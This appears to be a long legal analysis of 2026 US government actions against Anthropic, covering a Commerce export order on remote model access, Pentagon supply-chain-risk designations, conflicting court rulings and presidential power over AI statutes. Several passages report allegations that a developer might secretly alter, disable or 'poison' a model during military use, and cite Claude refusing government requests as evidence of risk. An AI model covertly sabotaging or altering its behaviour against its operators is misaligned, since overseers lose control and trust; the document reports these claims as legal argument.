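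The U.S. Code defines "export" to include sending a commodity, software or technology out of the country. If an engineer in Toronto prompts Anthropic's model, Commerce would have to show that one of these items went to Toronto. If the engineer is instead a French citizen working in Boston, Commerce would have to use the deemed export rule, which covers the release of controlled technology or source code. It would then have to show that Anthropic's reply to the prompt was a "release" of the technology in the model.

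Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that giving users access to Fable does not release its technology. In a 2016 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that a release has to reveal the technology to someone, and that theoretical or potential access is not enough. Fable's users never see its weights, design or source code. Letting an employee work directly with the weights is different, because the weights are the technology.

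BIS's treatment of ordinary software supports the same conclusion. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. The rule on deemed exports covers source code but not object code, even though a determined engineer can recover something like the source code from the object code. If giving someone a whole program in object code is not a deemed export, it would be odd to treat letting them use a program on a remote server as one.

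BIS also told companies in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. All three opinions were still on its website when Commerce wrote to Anthropic. After *Loper Bright*, that history helps the challenger, because a judge has more reason to respect a reading an agency has held for 17 years than one it adopted in a letter to one company.

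The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access. The vote is weak evidence for the claim, made by opponents of the order, that Congress thought Commerce lacked this power. One chamber's vote in 2026 cannot show what Congress meant in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt about a power that already exists.

### The government's best replies

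Commerce's main textual argument is that the definitions of "export" and "technology" both begin with "includes", so the examples that follow are not a complete list and a court could add remote access to them. That wording leaves room for other kinds of export, but Commerce would still have to explain why remote access is one of them when BIS had said for years that it was not.

A more practical reply relies on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. A foreign laboratory could send Fable millions of questions and use the answers to build a model with some of the same abilities. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of doing this. Tech Policy Press mentions a report, from a single source, that officials acted partly because they feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this concern with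 it.

Distillation gives a government a reason to control access to a model, but it fits the legal definition badly. The foreign laboratory gets answers and has to build its own model from them, much as an engineer has to reconstruct source code from object code. Distillation also takes an enormous number of questions, so it is a weak reason to require a licence for someone who asks ten a week. A limit on bulk use would address the risk more directly.

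The government's strongest argument is that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology. The statute defines technology to include information "necessary for the development, production, or use of an item". If Mythos writes code that someone needs to operate a controlled hacking tool, the code is arguably controlled technology, and Anthropic has plainly sent it to the user. Rozenshtein thinks this theory could cover dangerous outputs without treating all use of a model as an export.

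The theory would support a narrower order than the one Commerce wrote. Commerce's letter required a licence for the two models without identifying any dangerous outputs or the controlled items those outputs would help someone build or use. To justify restricting all access because some answers are dangerous, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block those answers. A judge might well defer to the government on that factual question, but would still have to accept that Commerce can require a licence for millions of harmless replies to stop a few harmful ones.

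### Whether the order raised a major question

The major questions doctrine would probably add little to these arguments. In *Learning Resources*, Gorsuch went through four signs that an official is claiming too much power. Three favour a challenger here, because Commerce was using the statute in a new way, its earlier practice pointed the other way, and the key words are general. The fourth favours the government, because BIS's normal work is export control, whereas the agency that tried to impose a vaccine mandate in 2021 normally regulates workplace hazards.

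The lawyers would also argue about how big the question is. Commerce could describe the order as a temporary restriction on two products from one company, while a challenger would focus on the power behind it, which could apply to any cloud service with foreign users. The challenger's approach seems closer to the Court's in such cases. In *Learning Resources*, Roberts considered what the President's reading would allow as well as the tariffs he had imposed. But the order concerned foreign access and national security, where Kavanaugh and the two justices who joined his dissent would not apply the doctrine.

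### Published software and informational materials

Anthropic could also have argued that Fable fell under Section 734.7 of the export regulations, which excludes software that a company has already published. Harvard Law Review calls this a "plausible out", since anyone could subscribe to Fable before the order.

The publication argument is harder to make because Anthropic sold access to Fable and never released the model itself. It works best as a reply to the government's theory. Giving people access is an export only if it hands over the model, and in that case Anthropic had already handed Fable to the public. Commerce could answer that publication requires freedom to pass the software on, which Anthropic's customers did not have. The argument would also be weaker for Mythos, which Anthropic did not offer for general use.

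The emergency-powers Act's exemption for informational materials may also apply. Congress wrote it into the Export Control Reform Act twice, in sections 4813(b) and 4817(b)(4), so Commerce cannot use that Act to control anything the exemption covers, although Harvard Law Review describes the exemption as a limit that the export regulations lack. Whether it covers a model's answers is unsettled. A written explanation of a tax rule is a lot like a page from a book, but a working program that breaks into a server is not. The exemption also excludes some materials already under older export controls.

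### The lawsuit and the withdrawal

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On June 23, it sued in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., asking the court to cancel the order and stop the government from enforcing it (*Legion Legaltech v. United States*). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026) reported that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable and argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act. The complaint also relied on the exception for informational materials.

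Commerce withdrew the order a week later, and the case does not appear to have produced a ruling on whether remote access is an export. This is common when the government withdraws an order early, because federal courts may decide only live disputes. If Legion can use Fable again, a judge has no order to cancel, and the government can ask the court to dismiss the case as moot, meaning a ruling would no longer have any practical effect.

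A defendant could use this rule to avoid judgment by stopping when sued and starting again later, so courts let a case continue unless the defendant shows that the conduct is not reasonably likely to recur. This applies to security agencies too. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government took an American off its No Fly List during his lawsuit and said it would not put him back on the basis of the information it then had. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this was not enough to end the case.

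Legion would have had good evidence for that argument. Lutnick had reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the controls if circumstances changed. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they do not follow the voluntary process in the President's June executive order. The government could answer that Commerce's June order responded to one flaw in particular models and that Anthropic had since dealt with it. If S&P Global is right that Commerce reversed its order only in part, a customer still restricted would not need the exception.

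Even a customer with a good legal argument may drop its challenge once its service is back, because it has a business to run and little to gain from a ruling. Anthropic also had reason to negotiate, because each week in court could have meant another week without its best products. The June order is therefore good evidence that Commerce is able to shut down a model for 18 days, but almost no evidence that the law allows it.

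### What a broad reading means for civilian statutes

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, whose section on frontier models disclaims mandatory licensing. Ten days later, Commerce imposed a licence requirement under a 2018 statute. Congress had not voted on licensing frontier AI, and Commerce had not made a rule that applied to every developer. If courts accept a broad enough reading of an old security statute, officials can regulate AI without new legislation.

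The order did not displace any civilian statute. As with sanctions, a conflict would arise mainly if a state required developers to admit outside testers and one of those testers was foreign.

Congress could prevent this by passing a later, more specific statute. The statute could say that remote use of a model is not an export, or that Commerce must give written reasons and let the order expire after 30 days unless it completes a public process. Rozenshtein argues that Congress will have to create a framework with meaningful standards if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off. Congress could also expand Commerce's power. If the Senate passes the Remote Access Security Act and the President signs it, developers will lose their best argument against the next order.

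A statute meant to narrow an existing power needs to name that power. Courts usually apply a specific provision over a general one, but they are reluctant to find that Congress has cancelled an earlier power without saying so. Other powers may also allow the same restriction. The Export Control Reform Act expressly preserves the State Department's control over arms exports, so if Congress barred only Commerce from restricting remote access to a model, the State Department could still try to put the model on its munitions list.

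## Getting the order before a judge, and how far judges defer

A developer that thinks an official has exceeded his powers still needs a court that can hear its case. Most challenges to federal agencies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. It lets a judge set aside an agency's final action if it breaks the law or is "arbitrary", which usually means the agency ignored the evidence or gave no reasoned explanation. Congress has limited this right in security matters, but some of the limits are narrower than they first appear.

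### What the Administrative Procedure Act leaves out

Agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before they adopt it, but they can skip those steps for a "military or foreign affairs function". If the Pentagon skipped them for a rule on AI suppliers, a supplier could not challenge the missing comment period, but it could still ask a judge to strike the rule down as unlawful.

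A separate exception does block APA review of "military authority exercised in the field in time of war", such as a commander's orders in a combat zone. During the 1991 Gulf War, a soldier challenged a Food and Drug Administration rule that let the military give troops unapproved drugs without their consent. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reviewed the rule because the soldier was not challenging battlefield commands, but upheld it. The exception is even less likely to cover a Pentagon letter to a software company in San Francisco.

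The APA also does not cover the President, because the Supreme Court held in 1992 that he is not an "agency". A company can usually sue the officials who carry out his order instead.

The exemption for export controls is much broader because it covers court review as well as the comment procedures. A developer that receives an export order like Anthropic's in June therefore can't ask a judge to set it aside under the APA as arbitrary. It can still bring constitutional claims, and it can argue that the official acted "ultra vires", or outside his legal powers, but an ultra vires claim is much harder to win than an ordinary APA case. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court required a challenger to show that the agency had gone entirely beyond its powers and violated a specific prohibition in a statute. The Court compared such a claim to a "Hail Mary pass". Under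 that test, a developer with the better reading of the word "export" could lose if the government's reading was at least arguable.

### Statutes that bar review or choose the court

Congress can bar courts from reviewing particular decisions, as it did for the State Department's choice of items for the munitions list. Courts read these bars narrowly when someone brings a constitutional claim. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the CIA had dismissed an employee after he told the agency he was gay. The Supreme Court held that he could not challenge the dismissal under the APA, because the statute left such decisions to the director's judgment. But he could still argue that the dismissal violated the Constitution, because Congress had not clearly barred constitutional claims.

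The D.C. Circuit took a similar approach in 2014, after President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. A statute barred courts from reviewing the President's decision, but the court held that due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure, entitled the company to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it.

Other statutes specify which court hears the challenge. An agency can exclude a risky supplier under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and the supplier then has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the only court that can review the exclusion. Appeals courts don't hear witnesses, so the supplier has to argue mostly from documents, many of which the agency chose. It also can't file in a part of the country where it expects more sympathetic judges.

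### Deference since *Egan*

Once a security case reaches a judge, the government will probably cite *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan worked at a submarine base in Washington State. The Navy refused him a security clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking, then dismissed him because his job required a clearance. An appeals court ruled that a civil service board could decide whether the refusal was justified. The Supreme Court reversed 5–3, reasoning that a clearance decision is a prediction about how someone will handle secrets, and that outsiders are badly placed to second-guess it.

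Government lawyers like to quote the Court's remark in Egan that, "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", judges are reluctant to intrude on military and national security affairs. Congress can therefore pass a statute directing judges to look more closely. Egan also concerned access to the government's own secrets, which nobody has a right to. Applying the same reasoning to an order that stops a company from selling its own product to the public would extend it much further.

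The Court has since deferred to officials in cases with higher stakes for private citizens. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), it accepted their judgment that even training a terrorist group in peaceful methods can help the group commit violence. But it refused to defer on what the First Amendment means, and said that security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role". In 2019 the Court rejected the Commerce Department's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, because the evidence suggested that officials had invented the reason after deciding to add the question.

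After these cases, judges still defer to officials mainly on predictions of danger, but they should also check that officials acted on the prediction they are defending. Two courts applied these rules to Anthropic's exclusion from military work and reached opposite results.

### The contract dispute

In fall 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, was discussing adding Claude to its GenAI.mil platform. It told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on military use, and Anthropic agreed to drop all but the two on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Dario Amodei told officials that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He also offered several times to help the department switch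 to another supplier.

Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms on February 26, 2026, the day before Hegseth's deadline. The next afternoon, President Trump announced on social media that he was ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

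Hegseth made the two formal designations on March 3, each under a different statute. His reasons came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its red lines. He also cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Media reports that Anthropic put before the court identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from a small AI news site, describes those reports.

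### Two definitions of a supply-chain risk

The two statutes differ in several ways, but both require a written finding that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | 2010 concern about attacks on Pentagon systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
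| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What it covers | The Pentagon's national-security systems | Information technology used by federal agencies |
| Advance notice to the supplier | Not in the statute | Required, unless the need is urgent |
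| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, the only court allowed |

Anthropic filed both cases on March 9. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the President's order, Hegseth's order and the § 3252 designation while the case before her continued.

### The April stay decision

Anthropic had less success at the D.C. Circuit, which it asked to suspend the § 4713 designation until the court ruled. Judges Henderson, Katsas and Rao refused on April 8, in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

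According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's online case file, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the harm of a stay, which would have meant judges managing how the Pentagon obtained vital AI technology "during an active military conflict". The court did agree to hear the case quickly and held the argument on May 19.

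A stay decision is provisional, and Henderson, who joined this one, later sided with Anthropic. The reasoning also depends on the kind of order in dispute. Suspending the designation would have interfered with the military's choice of suppliers in wartime. That problem would not arise if a judge suspended an order against publishing a safety report, although the government could still claim that publication would help the enemy.

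### The California ruling

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. The measures she found unlawful included Hegseth's post banning contractors from doing any business with the company. The government conceded that no statute authorised the ban, and argued that the post was therefore not a real order that a court could review. Lin held that she could review it despite the lack of statutory authority, because the head of the department had issued it in definite terms with immediate effect, and contractors had begun to reconsider their ties with Anthropic.

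On its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions. The government then had to show that it would have acted the same way without those statements. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post, and Michael treated the company's statements to the press as part of the risk in his memo. Lin called this direct evidence of retaliation.

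The government replied that Amodei had spoken about AI safety for years, and that it acted only after Anthropic refused the contract term. That is a reasonable point about timing, but Lin noted that the restrictions had been in place for two years and no one at the Pentagon had raised a supply-chain concern. Government lawyers had also told her that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said. If that was the real worry, signing would not have removed it.

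Lin read § 3252 more narrowly than the Pentagon did. She held that it covers hidden acts such as sabotage, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She wrote that the designation failed "even according maximum deference", because officials had no concrete reason to suspect sabotage.

The rest of the record didn't help the government. Michael wrote his memo one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael was the under secretary for research and engineering. The department hadn't recorded which less intrusive measures it considered. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract.

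The government also dropped the memo's main warning. Anthropic submitted evidence that it can't reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not dispute this. It argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before use, and that the Pentagon decides when to install it.

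This mistake also mattered to the due process claim, because Anthropic could have corrected it if officials had shown the company their reasons before acting. Lin relied partly on a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier about Hesai, a maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. That court had required notice and a chance to respond before such a listing, unless the government showed a particular need for urgency. Lin found no such need in Anthropic's case.

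Anthropic lost its separation-of-powers claim, which was that neither Congress nor the Constitution gave the President power to order every agency to stop using its products. Judge Lin held that exceeding a statute is not by itself a constitutional violation, and that Anthropic had not shown that the President clearly lacked constitutional authority. She could still stop agencies from carrying out his order because it was retaliation for speech. A developer challenging a similar order will therefore do better to identify a right the President violated than to argue generally that he exceeded his authority.

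The ruling did not require the Pentagon to buy anything. Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its own AI supplier, but she objected to what it did beyond that.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, which the D.C. Circuit decided on September 25, 2026, Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, upheld the designation under § 4713. He found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a risk covered by the statute.

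The majority gave the words of § 4713 their broad dictionary meanings. To "manipulate" a product is to arrange, operate or control it skilfully, and to "deny" a function is to decline to allow it. A supplier can do both openly and with good intentions. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble but held that the definition depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case.

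On the facts, the majority pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The argument about the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Anthropic's lack of a remote switch didn't matter to the majority, because the company shapes each new version through training and the military can't keep using old versions forever.

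According to Bot Mutiny, the majority accepted Hegseth's decision to make a "clean break" because he would otherwise have had to examine every possible use of Claude by each main contractor. That reasoning makes the requirement to consider less intrusive measures quite easy to satisfy, since a complete ban is nearly always simpler to administer than a partial one.

Anthropic also complained that the Pentagon had skipped the advance notice that § 4713 normally requires. The Pentagon sent its supporting documents on March 19, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on June 3. The majority held that this later exchange satisfied due process and made any earlier mistake harmless. The weakness of this rule is that an agency could exclude a company without warning, reject its objections afterwards, and then cite the rejection as proof that a hearing would have changed nothing.

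The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety. But it found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation.

Judge Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words before it, such as "sabotage", and so covers "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She did not think this described a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms. She also warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse writes in its summary that she argued Anthropic *did* fall within the definition, which appears to be an error for "did not".

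### Why the courts disagreed

The wording of the statutes explains much of the split. Lin had to find a possible "adversary" who might "subvert" a system, while the D.C. Circuit needed only a person who might "manipulate" a product. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under her statute's narrower definition.

The remaining question is whether the majority read § 4713 correctly. In its favour, Congress could have copied the 2010 definition in 2018 but chose wider words, and courts usually assume that such a change is deliberate. Congress also attached "maliciously" to only one of the acts on the list, which suggests that the others don't all require malice.

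On the other side, replacing "adversary" with "any person" may only have spared officials from proving that a saboteur worked for a hostile country. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements pointed to different threats. The majority's reading also covers almost every AI company, since they train their models to refuse some requests. That makes Henderson's reading seem more plausible, because Congress would hardly have needed to list sabotage and malicious code if ordinary product design were enough.

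The two courts reviewed different actions, which may explain why they disagreed over free speech even though both applied the same First Amendment. Lin considered the President's order, the ban on contractors and the § 3252 designation together, and a ban on business unrelated to the military looks a lot like punishment. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under § 4713, and a customer has an ordinary reason to stop buying from a supplier that refuses its terms.

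But this explanation is incomplete. Hegseth made both designations on the same day, in the same dispute and based on the same memo, so it is hard to see how Anthropic's speech could have been a substantial reason for one and played no part in the other. The courts seem to have differed mainly in how much they demanded from the government. Lin required proof that the Pentagon would have acted the same way if Anthropic had kept quiet, while the majority accepted the refused contract term as a sufficient explanation.

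They also drew different conclusions from the same events. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin treated this as a technical problem that Anthropic had quickly worked to fix, while the majority treated refusals of government requests as evidence of risk. Lin also stressed that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he did not object to Claude's use in the overseas operation. The majority stressed the uncertainty that the episode had caused.

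The majority's evidence about refusals has a gap, because the refusals came from safeguards built into the model, while the two disputed restrictions were only contract terms. To link the refusals to the restrictions, the Pentagon had to predict that Anthropic would train a later version to enforce its contract terms. A court that gives "more deference" to security assessments (the majority's words, as quoted by CCIA) will accept that prediction on less evidence than Lin wanted.

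Which judges heard the case probably mattered as well. At the May argument, Katsas and Rao asked whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all, while Henderson called his decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Trump appointed both judges in the majority, and Biden appointed Lin. But George H.W. Bush, a Republican, appointed Henderson, so party alone doesn't explain the votes.

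### The rehearing petition and the appeals

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing by the panel or by the full court (en banc). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) summarises the petition, in which Anthropic argues that the majority gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, wrongly excused the missing notice, and overlooked the Pentagon's own words about the company's "ideology". Anthropic adds that an American company has now received less procedural protection than the court's earlier decisions gave alleged foreign terrorist organisations.

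Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks one is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but the clash with the *Hesai* ruling gives the judges another reason to rehear this case. Former defence secretary Leon Panetta and other former security officials have urged them to do so, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

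Morse treated the petition as undecided on November 20, and it still appears to be pending as of December 5, 2026. The § 4713 designation therefore stands. If the full court refuses to hear the case, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to take it.

In the California case, the government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The appeal may now resume, although Lin's August ruling has largely superseded the injunction. A win for Anthropic there would not lift the § 4713 designation, which only the D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court can set aside.

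### What the cases mean for a civilian statute

Both rulings are about what the military buys. Neither court had to decide whether a law regulating AI developers is valid, and the designations don't release Anthropic from such a law.

The government usually has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. Courts apply a more lenient free speech test when it manages its own staff and contractors. Lin refused to use that test because the government had gone well beyond managing a contract, though she thought Anthropic would have won even under it. Officials would have a weaker claim to that test if they used a security power against a developer that sells nothing to the government, so a judge might examine their reasons more closely than the D.C. Circuit examined Hegseth's.

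The D.C. Circuit's deference is also less relevant to whether a statute is valid. The majority deferred on whether Claude was risky, but it interpreted § 4713 itself. A company's challenge to a state reporting duty is mostly a dispute about law, and there may be no official security assessment to defer to unless the federal government joins the case.

The majority's definition could still weaken a civilian statute indirectly. Suppose a state requires developers to train their models to refuse certain requests, and the Pentagon wants a version that accepts them. A developer that obeys the state would be controlling how its model works and declining to allow some functions. If motive is irrelevant, saying that the law required the restriction may not help the developer, and the Pentagon could exclude it for obeying a valid statute.

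Neither court considered that situation, and a judge might hesitate to call obedience to the law a security risk. But a developer would have to take the possibility seriously. Anthropic estimated that the measures against it, including the ban on business with contractors, would together cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A state fine for removing a safeguard could easily cost a developer less than losing the Pentagon and its contractors as customers.

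## Whether the President can set a federal AI statute aside

If Congress rather than a state required developers to train certain refusals into their models, a Pentagon demand for a version without those refusals would conflict with that law. Federal statutes bind the President and the officials who work for him. To set this one aside, his lawyers would probably have to argue that it intrudes on his command of the armed forces.

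### What the Constitution gives to Congress and the President

Article I of the Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states and with foreign countries, which easily covers AI models that companies sell nationwide. Congress can also declare war, raise and fund armies, and "make Rules for the Government and Regulation of the land and naval Forces". Congress used that last power to enact the military's criminal code, and could also use it to bar the military from letting AI launch nuclear weapons.

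Article II gives the President command of the armed forces, but it also requires him to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". He can veto a bill he dislikes, but once he has signed it or Congress has overridden his veto, he can't refuse to carry it out because he dislikes it. The question is harder when he claims that the law was never valid because it took away a power that belongs to him alone.

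### Jackson's three categories

Judges usually begin with *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills because a strike threatened the supply of weapons. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no power to do so. Five years earlier, Congress had considered letting Presidents seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it.

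Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result and wrote a separate opinion, which later courts have adopted as the main test. It sorts a President's actions by what Congress has done about the subject:

1. **Congress has authorised the action.** The President's power is then at its greatest. A Pentagon order that puts the Army first in line for computing capacity under the Defense Production Act would normally belong here.
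2. **Congress has been silent.** Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the result tends to depend on events. Suppose criminals were using a new model to attack hospitals, and the President ordered its developer to switch it off without relying on any statute.
3. **Congress has prohibited the action, expressly or by implication.** The President's power is then "at its lowest ebb", and he wins only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress can't limit. An order forbidding a developer to publish a safety plan would belong here if a federal statute required publication.

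The two sides often disagree about which category applies. The June 2026 export order against Anthropic falls into the first category if the Export Control Reform Act covers remote use of a model. If it doesn't, the order falls into the second, or into the third if Congress meant the Act's limits to be the limits of the President's power.

Because Congress has passed no general statute on frontier AI, Presidents can usually argue that their orders fall into one of the first two categories. A federal statute would move many possible orders into the third, even if it gave no agency new power to stop them.

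### Three Presidents who went against a statute

The oldest of the main cases is *Little v. Barreme* (1804). In 1799, during an undeclared war with France, Congress let the navy seize American ships sailing to French ports. President John Adams's administration told captains to seize ships sailing from French ports as well. Captain George Little seized the *Flying Fish* after it left a French port, and its owners sued him. The Supreme Court made Little pay damages even though he had followed orders. Chief Justice Marshall thought the President might have had the power to order such seizures if Congress had said nothing, but Congress had specified which ships the navy could take.

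President George W. Bush ordered a military commission to try Salim Hamdan, Osama bin Laden's former driver. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the Supreme Court held 5–3 that the commission violated the military justice code. It added that, whatever power a President has on his own, he may not disregard limits that Congress has validly imposed under its war powers. The government had not argued otherwise, so the Court never heard a full defence of the opposite view. Bush then asked Congress to authorise new commissions, which it did within four months of the ruling.

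In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court allowed the President to disregard a statute on passports. Congress had told the State Department to record "Israel" as the birthplace of any American born in Jerusalem who asked for it. Two administrations refused, because the United States then took no position on which country had sovereignty over the city. The Court held that the Constitution gives the President alone the power to recognise foreign governments. Chief Justice Roberts, dissenting, wrote that the Court had never before accepted a President's direct defiance of a statute on foreign affairs. But the majority declined to endorse a general presidential power over foreign affairs, so the case is little help to a President who wants to set aside a statute regulating AI software.

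### The case for exclusive power over military AI

A better argument for the President is that war can require speed. Suppose a foreign state is using AI to break into an American air defence network, and a statute bars the armed forces from using a new model until a civilian agency has reviewed it for 60 days. Commanders who obeyed might lose the network before the review ended. The framers gave command to one person because a legislature can't run a battle. In *Hamdan*, the Court quoted an 1866 opinion stating that Congress "cannot direct the conduct of campaigns".

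AI also makes it harder to separate equipment from tactics. Congress decides years ahead whether to buy an aircraft carrier, but an officer might switch models or loosen a safeguard during an operation. The President could argue that if Congress regulates those choices, it is directing how his forces fight.

The reply is that a rule made in advance for all operations does not direct any particular one. Congress has long made such rules, including a ban on torture that applies in wartime. A law that imposed a 60-day delay with no emergency exception would be badly written, but a President could ask Congress to amend it. This reply seems right for general limits on how the armed forces use AI, but it is much less convincing if Congress tries to control a single operation, for example by forbidding a commander to use a certain model against a certain target.

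The White House's objections to defence legislation follow roughly the same line. Section 903 of the House's annual defence bill would make the Pentagon send Congress its plans 60 days before changing a regional command. In July, the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026) argued that this infringes on the President's role as commander in chief. Section 1524 would require the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous weapons and set measures of human involvement. The budget office called that section imprecise and "overly bureaucratic", but did not call it unconstitutional. The President could still raise a constitutional objection later.

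### Commanding an army and regulating a company

The President has the weakest claim to set aside rules that govern companies, and a civilian AI statute consists mostly of such rules. When Truman seized the steel mills, his lawyers argued that soldiers in Korea needed steel. Justice Jackson answered that the President is not "Commander in Chief of the country, its industries and its inhabitants". A President would get much the same answer if he tried to excuse a developer from federal safety rules because the Army uses its models.

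| What a federal statute might require | Who has to obey | The President's claim to disregard it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers publish a safety plan | Companies | Very weak |
| Developers report dangerous capabilities, including those of military versions | Companies holding some military secrets | Weak, except for the secrets |
| The armed forces never let AI launch a nuclear weapon | The armed forces in every operation | Arguable, but probably weak |
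| The armed forces stop using one model in a battle already under way | Commanders in one operation | Strong |

The exception for secrets comes from *Egan*, the 1988 security clearance case, in which the Court said that the Constitution itself gives the President control over national-security information. The President might therefore be able to keep a classified test result out of a developer's report, but the developer would still have to file the rest.

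### The 2026 bills on military use

Two Democratic senators have proposed limits on the armed forces themselves. Elissa Slotkin introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* on March 17, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the longer *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* on June 2.

| | Slotkin | Gillibrand |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | No AI for launch or detonation | No AI for launch, detonation or choosing targets |
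| Domestic surveillance | No AI monitoring or targeting of people without an individual legal basis | No AI tracking, profiling or risk-scoring of citizens and permanent residents in the country, with exceptions |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision" | None, apart from listed types such as certain defences against incoming attacks |
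| Who can permit other autonomous weapons | The Defense Secretary personally, for up to a year at a time | Congress, by joint resolution, for three years at a time |
| Notice to Congress | Within 5 days after a waiver | 15 days before first use of a high-risk type of AI, or up to 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances |

A waiver lets an official suspend a statutory duty in stated circumstances. Slotkin's applies only to autonomous weapons, so nobody could waive the nuclear or surveillance limits. The Secretary would have to certify that extraordinary circumstances require the waiver and that the weapon is no more likely to go against its commander's intent than a trained human doing the same job. The test is demanding as written, but the Pentagon would measure its own weapons' performance and certify that they pass.

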